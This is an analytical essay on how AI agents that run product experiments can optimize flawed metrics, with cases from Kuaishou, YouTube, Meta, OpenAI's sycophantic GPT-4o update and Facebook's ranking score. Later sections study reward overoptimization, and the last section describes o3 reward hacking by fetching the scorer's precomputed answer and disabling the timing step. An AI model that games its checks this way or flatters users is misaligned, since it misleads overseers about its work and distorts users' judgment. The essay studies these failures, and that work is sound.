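Eight of the ten changes were for the main feed, where they raised the time people spent in the app by a total of 0.561 percent. The other two, for local services, brought in more than 100 million yuan a year in revenue. If all 100 tested changes had been useless, two or three would have passed a standard significance test by chance, so most of the ten probably work. But the researchers report no holdout that measured the changes together, and the winner's curse probably inflates the 0.561 percent total.

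Each copy of AgentX added 3.7 times as much app time per week as an engineer working in the traditional way. It made many more launches, but each one gained less. Its main-feed launches gained about 0.07 percent each, while the figures for engineers imply about 0.2 percent. An engineer's idea was also nearly twice as likely to reach launch as one of AgentX's.

One example went through the loop twice. AgentX wanted people to watch for longer, and it proposed promoting videos that people share, save or replay. If B is a video's existing score and P measures this later activity, the new score was

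S = B × (1 + βP)

Watch time rose by only 0.021 percent, which could have been chance, while the number of active devices fell slightly. The evaluating agent concluded that some low-quality bait also gets shared a lot. The second version was

S = B′ × (1 + β(u) × max(P − τ, 0))

It ignored activity below a threshold, made a weight depend on how active the user was, and replaced one score with another aimed more directly at watch time. Watch time then rose by 0.071 percent.

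The evaluator reasonably flagged a proxy as suspect and acted on that within one more round, which is what Barak would want from it. But no one checked whether the second version showed people less bait. It succeeded on watch time, and one of the three repairs had made the formula follow watch time more closely.

Lao and colleagues say that guardrails can veto a change, but AgentX combines several business goals into one score, so a fall in a single guardrail doesn't always stop a launch. AgentX automatically blocks changes that cause severe harm and sends those that cause moderate harm to a person, who can still approve them if the gain is large enough. This avoids the paralysis that Ethiraj and Levinthal found when no goal may ever get worse, but it also means that a large enough gain in watch time can outweigh damage elsewhere.

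### The kind of improvement agents find

The agents' best ideas at YouTube were mostly known techniques that nobody had tried there, such as another standard training method. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a controlled comparison. Agents built on three leading models had 12 hours to improve each of six published recommendation algorithms, with results scored on hidden test data. They improved the results by 16.1 percent on average. Most of the gains came from tuning numerical settings, changing the training procedure and combining several models, and new algorithms were rare.

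When the researchers supplied ideas from recent papers or human experts, the agents did 13.35 percent better than with their own ideas. So in these tests the agents were better at carrying out ideas than at coming up with them. This fits Barak's expectation that AI would help most with work whose results people can check quickly. But the benchmark gave the agents only 12 hours, no internet access and no users, so it can't show what an agent would find by learning from months of live results.

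AgentX's separate work on model design shows that a model can score better offline without improving results in live tests. Of 180 completed experiments, 104 beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's ranking model on public data. Kuaishou put 22 of them into live tests, where five improved the results and two were good enough to launch.

### How much people still decide

*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another Kuaishou system, which leaves much less to people. Its agent adjusts how the app ranks products for sale. People may stop a strategy that threatens the whole system, but they don't judge whether a strategy is beneficial. The agent tried five strategies in eight days, each on 10 percent of users for a day or two. The fifth raised the value of goods sold by 4.8 percent, while a human expert had reached 2.7 percent after 14 days.

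Chance could easily produce a difference as large as the one between the two results, so they don't show that the agent was better. The expert's version also did better on orders and clicks. Jiang and colleagues stress that all the guardrail metrics rose under the fifth strategy, but none rose significantly. Sales across the whole platform, one of these metrics, rose by 0.19 percent, with an interval from −0.38 to 0.76. The agent may therefore have moved some sales from other parts of the app instead of creating new ones.

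*AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a system at the games company NetEase that reads research, proposes and codes changes to a gaming community app, and tests them on past data. It completed 1,586 of these tests over several months. Engineers choose which changes go into live tests, and people decide in a formal review which ones to launch. Nine reviews reported gains in measures such as the time people spent on content.

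In *RecSys Factory*, Ao, Fang and Xu (2026) limit their agent at Tencent to diagnosing problems and suggesting changes, and leave the decision to an operator. They found that the agent's diagnosis was sometimes coherent, but acting on it would have broken a business rule the agent had no access to. Operators also had unwritten reasons for their decisions, such as an upcoming campaign or a regulatory freeze. Larkfield's managers probably know many such things that don't appear in any metric.

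The Tencent agent also found things that people had missed. For example, one item's actual weight in the ranking was 67 times lower than the value operators had set, because a separate system was overriding their setting.

*CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that comes closer to continuous control, changing the settings of a live recommender every three days. People choose the goal and budget and supervise the agent, but the plan is for automated limits to replace more of that supervision as confidence grows. The agent improved engagement on one service at no extra cost and saved computing resources on another.

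CORAL keeps only its last three cycles, or nine days, in memory because older results may no longer apply. If a change takes a month to drive people away, it will no longer be in the agent's memory by then. Meta also has a Ranking Engineer Agent, which manages ad-ranking experiments over days or weeks, according to Zhang and colleagues.

| System | What counts as success | How long people observed a change | Who can stop a launch |
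|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (Wang and colleagues) | One metric for the site, one for the page | Not reported | Engineers who review the results |
| AgentX (Lao and colleagues) | App time, revenue | At most three weeks | Reviewers, or an automatic block for severe harm |
| A/B Agent (Jiang and colleagues) | Value of goods sold | One or two days | People, but only for risks to the whole system |
| AutoLR (Zhang and colleagues) | Share of users viewing content, time, views | Not reported | Engineers, before the live test and before launch |
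| RecSys Factory (Ao and colleagues) | Mainly advertising revenue | 14 days for one set of changes | The operator |
| CORAL (Azhar and colleagues) | Engagement or computing cost | Three days per cycle | A supervisor |

The papers on YouTube, AgentX, A/B Agent and AutoLR are good evidence that agents can find changes that raise a company's metrics within days or weeks. None of them reports results from a long-run holdout, so they don't show whether those gains last. YouTube's goal is "long-term" user satisfaction, which its live tests only approximate.

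### Do the components have separate objectives?

The YouTube agents are the same model with different prompts, whereas Barak expected separately trained components. The fast agent is prompted to improve the proxy and maximise the north star metrics, so its objective overlaps with the slow agent's. Neither agent gains anything by exposing the other's mistakes.

AutoLR comes closer to what Barak describes. Several agents propose changes independently, and other agents then try to show that the proposals rest on false assumptions or would worsen some metric. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their records how much this debate contributed.

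AgentX gives its agents distinct jobs and improves the agents by rewriting their instructions. For the agent that proposes ideas, another AI uses a checklist to score the old and new instructions on the same tasks, and the system keeps the new ones if they score better. The score rose from 75 to 98 percent in five rounds. The proposing agent's own objective is therefore to satisfy the AI judge's checklist. The researchers don't test whether a higher score leads to better products.

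The clearest separation in these systems is between AI and ordinary software. In AutoLR, fixed programs run the training, read the metrics and decide whether to keep a change, and the agents can't edit the evaluation code. AgentX also uses ordinary code to extract scores from training records, because an AI might invent a number. This differs from Barak's hope that AI components would check one another, because a program that only copies a number from a file has no objective and doesn't share a language model's blind spots.

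AgentX also uses something like Christiano's process-based feedback when it designs models. Each proposal must include a prediction of what the training records will contain if the idea works for the stated reason. In one case, a new component seemed to improve the model slightly, but according to the records it had been switched off throughout, so AgentX did not count the gain. After a one-line repair, the component worked as described and the improvement was seven times larger. Under a similar rule, Larkfield would reject a faster page if the code meant to speed it up had never run.

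### What faster experiments do to a flawed metric

If a metric tracks the long-term goal reasonably well, testing more ideas helps, because the best of 1,000 is usually better than the best of ten. The danger is the minority of changes that raise the metric but harm the goal.

Suppose that 95 percent of the ideas at Larkfield are honest, and that their effects on two-week orders average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 percent. The other 5 percent are tricks, such as false "special offer" labels, which raise orders by 2 percent on average, with the same standard deviation. If Larkfield launches every idea that raises orders by more than 1.5 percent, it launches about the top tenth, and 35 percent of its launches are tricks. Now suppose agents produce ten times as many ideas and Larkfield still launches the same number. It can raise its threshold to 3 percent and launch only about the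 top hundredth, but this stricter selection increases the share of tricks among its launches to 86 percent.

A company that launches changes faster also builds more before it gets a warning. At the rates that Lao and colleagues report, three engineers would launch about three changes in 13 weeks, and three copies of AgentX would launch about 43. If customers take three months to lose trust, Larkfield would have a few changes to examine when retention fell if its engineers had made them, but dozens if the agents had, many of them built on earlier changes.

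Zhang and colleagues identified a related problem in their system, AutoLR, and call it the "KEEP ratchet". When AutoLR keeps a change, the changed code becomes the starting point for later experiments. If the gain was only luck, every later comparison starts from a version that is no better than the old one, or worse, while the records show steady progress.

Suppose Larkfield's agents try 1,000 useless changes on past data, each test has a standard error of 0.1 percent, and the system keeps any change that appears to gain more than 0.2 percent. It will keep about 23 changes and record a total improvement of 5.4 percent, although nothing has improved. AutoLR kept about 4 or 5 percent of its changes, each based on a single run, with its check for random variation switched off. The researchers can't tell how much of the recorded progress was real, and they recommend repeating a test before its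 result changes the starting point. Because people control the live tests, the immediate harm is mostly wasted effort.

A shared memory can also prolong the effects of a wrong rejection. AgentX records why each experiment failed so that later agents avoid similar ideas. It would probably have rejected YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, because the benefits took months to appear. Later agents could then have avoided a whole line of work on quality because of one early result.

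Agents could reduce these risks if companies used some of the time agents save to run longer tests. Larkfield could run a year-long holdout and record in every entry of its agents' memory how long the test had lasted. But long tests can occupy settings that shorter tests need. Of the ideas that AgentX rejected before coding, 65 percent needed a setting that was unavailable, in some cases because a holdout was using it. A company that measures its agents by the number of launches they produce will be tempted to end the holdout.

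## Does the company pay when the distant goal is lost?

If Larkfield loses customers because it ended a holdout too early, it has a reason to find out why. The commenter who disagreed with Christiano in 2022 relied on this incentive when arguing that companies would deal with dishonest AI. But the incentive works only if the company bears the loss, and a bad metric can also hurt people outside the company.

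The false "special offer" labels hurt Larkfield, because customers stop trusting it and profit falls. Now suppose an AI component learns to suggest wine and crisps at checkout to customers who are trying to buy less of them. Orders rise during the two-week test and are still higher ten years later. The suggestions bring in $10 million a year in profit, but Larkfield loses $2 million a year from customers who resent them. Customers lose the equivalent of $30 million a year in health and money. Larkfield still gains $8 million a year and gets closer to its ten-year profit goal, even though it and its customers together are $22 million a year worse off.

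A court could make Larkfield pay for some of the harm. But if the chance of that is one in ten each year, the suggestions stay profitable unless the payment is more than $80 million.

Company leaders often argue that failing the long-term goal eventually hurts the company too. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that profiting from decisions that are bad for people's well-being is "not good for the company, over the long run" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on the stand amid claims Meta failed to protect kids online*). Several recent cases let us check how well this argument holds.

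### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one failure in unusual detail. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers put pleasing users ahead of being honest or useful. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

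OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards that reflect several things, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed ChatGPT's memory of its users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

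Suppose a user asks whether to put all her savings into a weak business idea. An honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on the thumbs reward, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs reward has a fifth of the total weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If it has two-fifths, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. So two changes that each moved a fifth of the weight toward pleasing users would look safe separately, but if OpenAI launched them together, the model would flatter people.

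OpenAI tested the combined model before launch. Its offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. No evaluation measured sycophancy directly. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

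The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training makes a model better at earning a thumbs-up, it will do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for anyone.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that in a test with 100,000 users, a new model raises the share of answers they approve of from 80 to 82 percent but badly harms 50 of them. Even if those 50 disapproved of every answer, they would lower the average by only about 0.04 percentage points.

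OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and monitored early use over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The rollback started four days after the release started.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations and give more weight to hands-on testing. The launch rule is stronger than Larkfield's guardrails because a tester can object to a harm that no metric measures yet.

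The case supports the view that companies correct problems that hurt them. The update publicly embarrassed OpenAI, and restoring the old version was easy. But the flattery was crude enough for ordinary users to notice within hours. A model that flattered people a little more subtly might have kept its good scores and stayed in use.

### What happened to user signals afterwards

OpenAI had been training models on users' preferences before the April update. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reproduces a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, who spoke to people involved in the training. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred. OpenAI then used a distillation of their choices to train GPT-4o, which staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

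Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers and vote for one. They also increased ChatGPT's daily users, which one person who worked on the model called "a 'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates because the model was so popular.

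According to the same report, some users became delusional or manic during long conversations with GPT-4o. A support group had collected 250 cases, most of them involving ChatGPT, and families of people who had died by suicide or become delusional sued OpenAI. OpenAI and others say it is unclear how much AI contributed and whether these people would have become ill anyway. These cases can't settle the question because they don't include comparable people who never used the chatbot.

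OpenAI said in October 2025 that hundreds of thousands of users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is fewer than one in 800, and many of those people would have had such symptoms without ChatGPT. Still, a company that looked only at averages could miss a very large number of people.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared more about whether people had done what they came for than about clicks or time spent, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. It said it also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness.

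Users and competitors soon put pressure on OpenAI in the other direction. When OpenAI released the less agreeable GPT-5 that month, many users complained that it was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In December, with Google catching up, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". According to the report Low reproduces, Altman told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena. Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and safety systems, and the company said it had adjusted its training so that the feedback would not have too much influence.

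This shows that OpenAI still had the same reason to use the signals after the failure, because they brought in users when the company badly wanted them. It does not show that OpenAI broke its promise from May. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite protests from people who had become attached to it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had taken complaints about lost warmth into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot should be. Letting users choose is a good solution if they can judge what is good for them.

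### When people like an answer that harms them

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read AI answers about an imagined conflict. In the other, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or one that could disagree with them.

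After the live discussion, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI were about 25 percent more convinced they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted that AI more, and were about 13 percent more willing to use it again. Some described it as objective or fair.

Participants in these experiments said what they would do right after one conversation. The researchers did not measure whether they lost friends or kept using the AI for months. Some participants were probably in the right, and encouragement is not always a mistake. But the researchers assigned people at random, so the differences between groups are good evidence that flattery changed participants' judgment and made the product more attractive.

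This is a problem for any company that treats return visits as proof of usefulness. Bing adopted sessions per user because people who get bad search results will eventually go elsewhere. But a user who enjoys a flattering answer also has a reason to come back, so the behaviour OpenAI wanted to avoid would raise the same metric. Some of the harm also falls on the other person in the quarrel, who may never have used the AI.

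Better surveys would help with some of this. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023 they collected posts from the Twitter accounts of 806 people, who each rated posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for them and posts they would have seen in a list of the latest from accounts they followed.

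Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better. But among political posts, 62 percent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the simple list. Hostility to the other political side appeared in 46 percent of the algorithm's political posts, compared with 38 percent in the simple list. People did not prefer the algorithm's political posts, and said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents.

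Milli and colleagues then ranked the posts by what people said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it also tended to remove posts from the other political side. So asking people what they want can correct for clicks they regret, but it may not protect things that benefit society but few people ask for. It would not correct for flattery either, since Cheng's participants said they preferred it.

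### Facebook's change of 2018

Facebook had already tried to replace a bad metric with a better one. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that he was changing its product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. He told investors that recent changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut use by about 50 million hours a day.

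Facebook accepted this short-term loss partly out of self-interest. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, people had been commenting and posting less during 2017, and staff worried that these users might eventually leave. The company's leaders therefore had a long-term goal and a plausible theory of how to reach it, and they were willing to wait.

But a computer can't directly measure whether an interaction is meaningful, so Facebook used a score. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare with no added text was worth five, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Facebook adjusted these points according to how close the people were, and showed people more of the posts it predicted would score highly.

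Suppose one post about a neighbour's new baby gets 40 likes and two long comments, while a post insulting a politician gets ten likes and 12 long comments from people arguing. The first scores 100 and the second 370. Both led to social interaction, but the score doesn't measure whether that interaction was meaningful.

Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were changing what they posted. One party in Poland estimated that the new ranking had increased the negative share of its posts from half to 80 percent. Data scientists also warned that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing since long before the change. But the researchers were describing how people had responded to the ranking, which Facebook could alter.

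One proposal was to stop favouring posts that Facebook expected to spread through long chains of reshares, which it did for political and health topics in spring 2020. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg would not accept a "material tradeoff" with the score for meaningful interactions, according to an internal summary. In August 2021, more than three years after the original change, Facebook began to expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

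Facebook was also slow to change the weight of the angry emoji, according to documents that the Washington Post described in 2021. From 2017, an angry reaction counted five times as much as a like. Facebook reduced this to four times in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news, but Facebook did not cut the weight to zero until September 2020, after reducing it to 1.5 that April. People then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not change.

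That last result does not fit well with the theory that companies keep a harmful metric only because it is profitable. Removing the angry emoji apparently did Facebook no harm, yet the company took about three years to do it. Managers had feared a loss that did not happen, and they judged proposals by their effect on the score that had caused the problem. The score was supposed to stand for a healthier service, but managers would not accept changes that made the service healthier if they lowered the score.

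### Time spent, in court

In 2026, American courts heard evidence about an older metric, the time people spend on a service. The first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach trial was in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a young woman known as Kaley, said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and worsened her depression.

Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed the jury a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg said he wanted people to spend 12 percent more time on Meta's products in 2016 (Slashdot, 2026, quoting the Wall Street Journal). Zuckerberg replied that the company used to give teams such goals but no longer does. *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026) reports that, in a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he said time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" until around 2017.

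Lanier also presented a 2022 list of Instagram "milestones" that projected average use would rise from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. KQ2 reports that Zuckerberg denied these were goals, saying, "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see". He described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the service valuable, according to the Daily Journal.

A forecast differs from a target because no one has to be rewarded for meeting it. But if managers have to explain every shortfall, their teams may well treat the forecast as a target. The document alone is not enough to tell whether teams at Instagram did so.

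Zuckerberg's defence depends on what he called a "basic assumption", that people use something more if it is valuable to them. This is often true, and Twitter users slightly preferred the posts that the algorithm chose. But the assumption can fail. In the experiments on flattery, people were more willing to return to an AI that had made them less willing to repair a friendship.

*YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that YouTube set a similar goal in 2013, to reach a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering, told the jury that YouTube is designed to give people value, not to maximise time. He also said that YouTube would regard endless scrolling as a failure, because it means people can't find what they want (The Star, *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*,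 2026). Lanier pointed out that Goodrow's pay rose with the share price. YouTube did accept a temporary fall in watch time when it demoted tabloid-style videos, which supports Goodrow's claim, though the change later increased watch time.

The jury found both companies negligent in March. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, it also found that they had known their services could harm children and had failed to warn users adequately. It awarded $6 million and ordered Meta to pay 70 percent of it. Meta replied that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app, and Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. Both said they would appeal. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports.

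The verdict concerned the design of the services and one person's injuries. It does not measure how much a time-spent metric harms the average teenager. The companies still deny that they designed their services to addict anyone.

Meta's share of the award was $4.2 million. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the company's 2025 revenue as $201 billion, so it takes in $4.2 million about every 11 minutes. But a single verdict can matter a great deal when thousands of people are waiting with similar cases. If 3,000 such cases each cost Meta the same amount, it would owe $12.6 billion.

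### A limit that the company can't trade away

American states also sued Meta in 2023 for designing its services to keep children on them. A court refused in June 2026 to dismiss the case before trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026). Meta settled in August, a week after the trial began.

Meta (2026) lists the main terms. People under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, which they can lift only with a parent's permission. The apps will block them between midnight and 6 a.m., mute most notifications during school hours and hide the number of likes on posts. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. PPC Land (2026) reports that Meta has six months to make the product changes.

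The states' two-hour limit works like a guardrail in a product test. A team may still find ways to make Instagram more engaging, but it can't gain anything from a third hour of use by most teenagers. Unlike AgentX's guardrails, this limit holds no matter how much advertising revenue Meta could gain by breaking it. However, two hours is far more than the 46 minutes that Instagram projected for its average user, so the limit mostly restrains the heaviest use.

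Meta will pay about $18 billion over ten years, but about $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and making matching payments. The remaining $12.7 billion is about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. That is a large penalty by historical standards, but a company could regard it as a cost of doing business. The restrictions on use may matter more, because they affect what Meta's teams can gain from future features.

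Meta also agreed to lower the daily limit to one hour per app if YouTube and TikTok joined. It argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. AEI points out that Meta would also be at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had to make the same changes. A company that corrects its metric when its rivals don't may lose users to them, and those users may be no better off.

Users can be caught in a similar trap. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2023). The average answer was $59. But on average they would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to stop. Many used TikTok mainly because they didn't want to be left out.

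These students look like satisfied customers to a company because they come back every day and would demand money to leave. No A/B test on individual users would reveal that they wished the service did not exist, because changing it for one student leaves everyone else on it. This is strong evidence against treating use as a measure of welfare, although it comes from only one group of students, and people who enjoy a service may exaggerate how glad they would be to see it go.

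The lawsuits continue. In October, Meta settled with another teenager just after jury selection began, leaving Snap as the only defendant expected at trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026).

### What made the losses visible

The cases differ greatly in how long a correction took.

| Problem | Who bore most of the loss | What exposed it | Time until the company acted |
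|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic ChatGPT update | Users, and OpenAI's reputation | Users and staff saw it in the answers | Four days |
| Extra weight for angry reactions | People reading Facebook | Internal research | About three years |
| Extra weight for posts likely to spread | People reading Facebook | Internal research, later leaked documents | Two years for political and health posts, longer for the rest |
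| Heavy use by teenagers | Teenagers and their families | Research, leaked documents and lawsuits | Three years from the states' lawsuit to the settlement |

OpenAI acted fastest, and it was also the company whose own reputation suffered most directly. But it only had to restore an old version of a model, while Facebook had to change a score that thousands of employees worked toward. So the comparison can't show whether OpenAI acted faster because it bore more of the loss or because its problem was easier to fix. These cases are also famous because something went badly wrong. Companies probably correct many bad metrics without outsiders hearing about it, and other harms may never have come to light.

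Poor advertisements were costing Google money, but Google learned this only through experiments that lasted months. A company can therefore miss even its own losses if it doesn't look for them, though self-interest gives it a reason to look.

When a product harmed users without reducing use, the pressure on the company came mostly from outside. Journalists published Facebook's documents, families and states sued, and courts made executives explain their metrics in public. This took years and depended on written records of what staff had known. A company that has AI agents run its experiments may keep better records than one that relies on people, since systems like AgentX log every experiment. But the logs will cover harm to users only if some agent or person was assigned to look for it.

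People inside the companies often noticed first. Facebook's data scientists warned about reshares, some OpenAI staff warned about training on users' preferences, and OpenAI's testers felt the April model was slightly off. Their managers overruled them or waited because the metrics looked good. If Larkfield replaced its testers with AI components that scored a page only by its OEC, nobody would object to the wine and crisps.

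## Do AI systems game local targets, and does correction help?

AI components that take over testing at Larkfield would have to report harms that the metrics miss and avoid gaming the metrics. Barak was more hopeful about this than Christiano, and researchers have since tested parts of both arguments.

### When a better score means worse work

Both sides accept that an AI can produce worse work by optimizing too hard for a score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens with reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use a reward model's scores to train another AI or to pick the best of its answers.

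Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as true quality, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then optimised an AI's answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

The fall followed a regular curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised AI's answers have moved from its original ones. If R is the gain in true quality, then

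R = d(α − βd) when the AI writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score

R = d(α − β log d) when developers train the AI by reinforcement learning

α reflects the early gain and β the later loss. With the first method, quality peaks at d = α/2β.

Suppose Larkfield's AI writes n descriptions of each product, and a small model picks the one it expects customers to like best. For this method, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve gives these results:

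| Descriptions to choose from | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 0 |

Larkfield would do best to stop at about 148 descriptions. With 24 million, the winner would have the highest predicted rating so far but would be no better than a description chosen at random. Gao and colleagues picked the formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

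For quality to fall, the small model has to be systematically wrong about unusual answers. For example, it may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and so reward absurdly long ones. The winner's curse doesn't explain the fall, because if the model's errors were random noise, a higher score would still mean higher quality on average, just by less than the score suggested.

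Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of data, so Larkfield couldn't use their results to calculate how many more customer ratings it needs. Larkfield could also collect new ratings as the AI's answers change. Under simplifying assumptions, training a new reward model in each of k rounds adds βd log k to the final quality.

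*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve in newer training methods that don't use a separate reward model. But Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out mistakes in people's judgements, such as the preference for flattery that misled OpenAI. Their AI was also too weak to manipulate the scoring deliberately, and they warn that the curves may not hold for one that can.

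### Can regularisation handle it?

Barak and Edelman thought regularisation could probably deal with over-optimisation. Regularisation here usually means penalising an AI for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Gao and colleagues tried this and found that the penalty worked like stopping the training early. It could keep the AI from going far past the peak, but it didn't make the peak higher. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. Stopping early is still valuable, since Larkfield would keep the whole gain by stopping at 148 descriptions. But the small model's score keeps rising after that point, so someone has to check true quality separately to know where to stop.

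*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result for AI that generates images. Training on a single score often produced pictures with simplified compositions and missing backgrounds. A penalty for moving away from the original model mostly slowed this down. When runs with and without the penalty reached similar scores, they had similar faults. Training on several scores at once delayed the faults and made them less severe, much as Grove's paired indicators are meant to do. However, the model could still come to rely mainly on shortcuts if training went on long enough.

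But over-optimisation doesn't always appear. *ViCo* (2026) describes training an AI to write code that reproduces charts. Over 2,000 steps, twice the usual length, the reward and a separate AI judge's ratings rose together for most of the run. After step 1,500, the judge's rating fell only from 3.6 to 3.5. *ViCo* attributes this to a reward based on checkable structure instead of a neural network's score. The result covers one task and relies on an AI judge, but it supports Barak's preference for concrete targets.

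The Google DeepMind paper *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. How far an AI has moved from its original behaviour is not a measure of how dangerous its actions are. Changing one line of code could stop Larkfield's timer early while leaving almost everything else the AI does the same.

Regularisation is therefore a reasonable way to handle a score that gradually becomes less accurate, provided the company sometimes checks the real goal, but it handles tampering poorly.

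### Cheating on coding and research tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) provides the clearest early evidence of tampering in ordinary technical work. METR gave AI models programming and AI research tasks and looked for runs in which a model raised its score without doing the task. It focused on o3, an OpenAI model from 2025.

In one task, o3 had to make a program run faster. The scoring software had already computed the correct answer to compare with o3's, so o3 wrote code that found this answer and returned it. The code also switched off a step needed to measure the running time properly. As a result, the program seemed correct and almost infinitely fast. This is very similar to the trick with Larkfield's timer.

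How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a smaller set of AI research tasks, which implies at least 30 percent of runs, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests the rate may have been higher because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks, though those tasks were also harder and METR ran them with different software. So a company can't assume that a cheating rate measured on one kind of work applies to another.

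These counts probably miss some cases. On runs by a different model, METR compared two ways of finding cheats: inspecting suspiciously high scores and having an AI read the records. Of the five cheats found, two were caught by both methods, two only by the AI, and one only by inspecting high scores.

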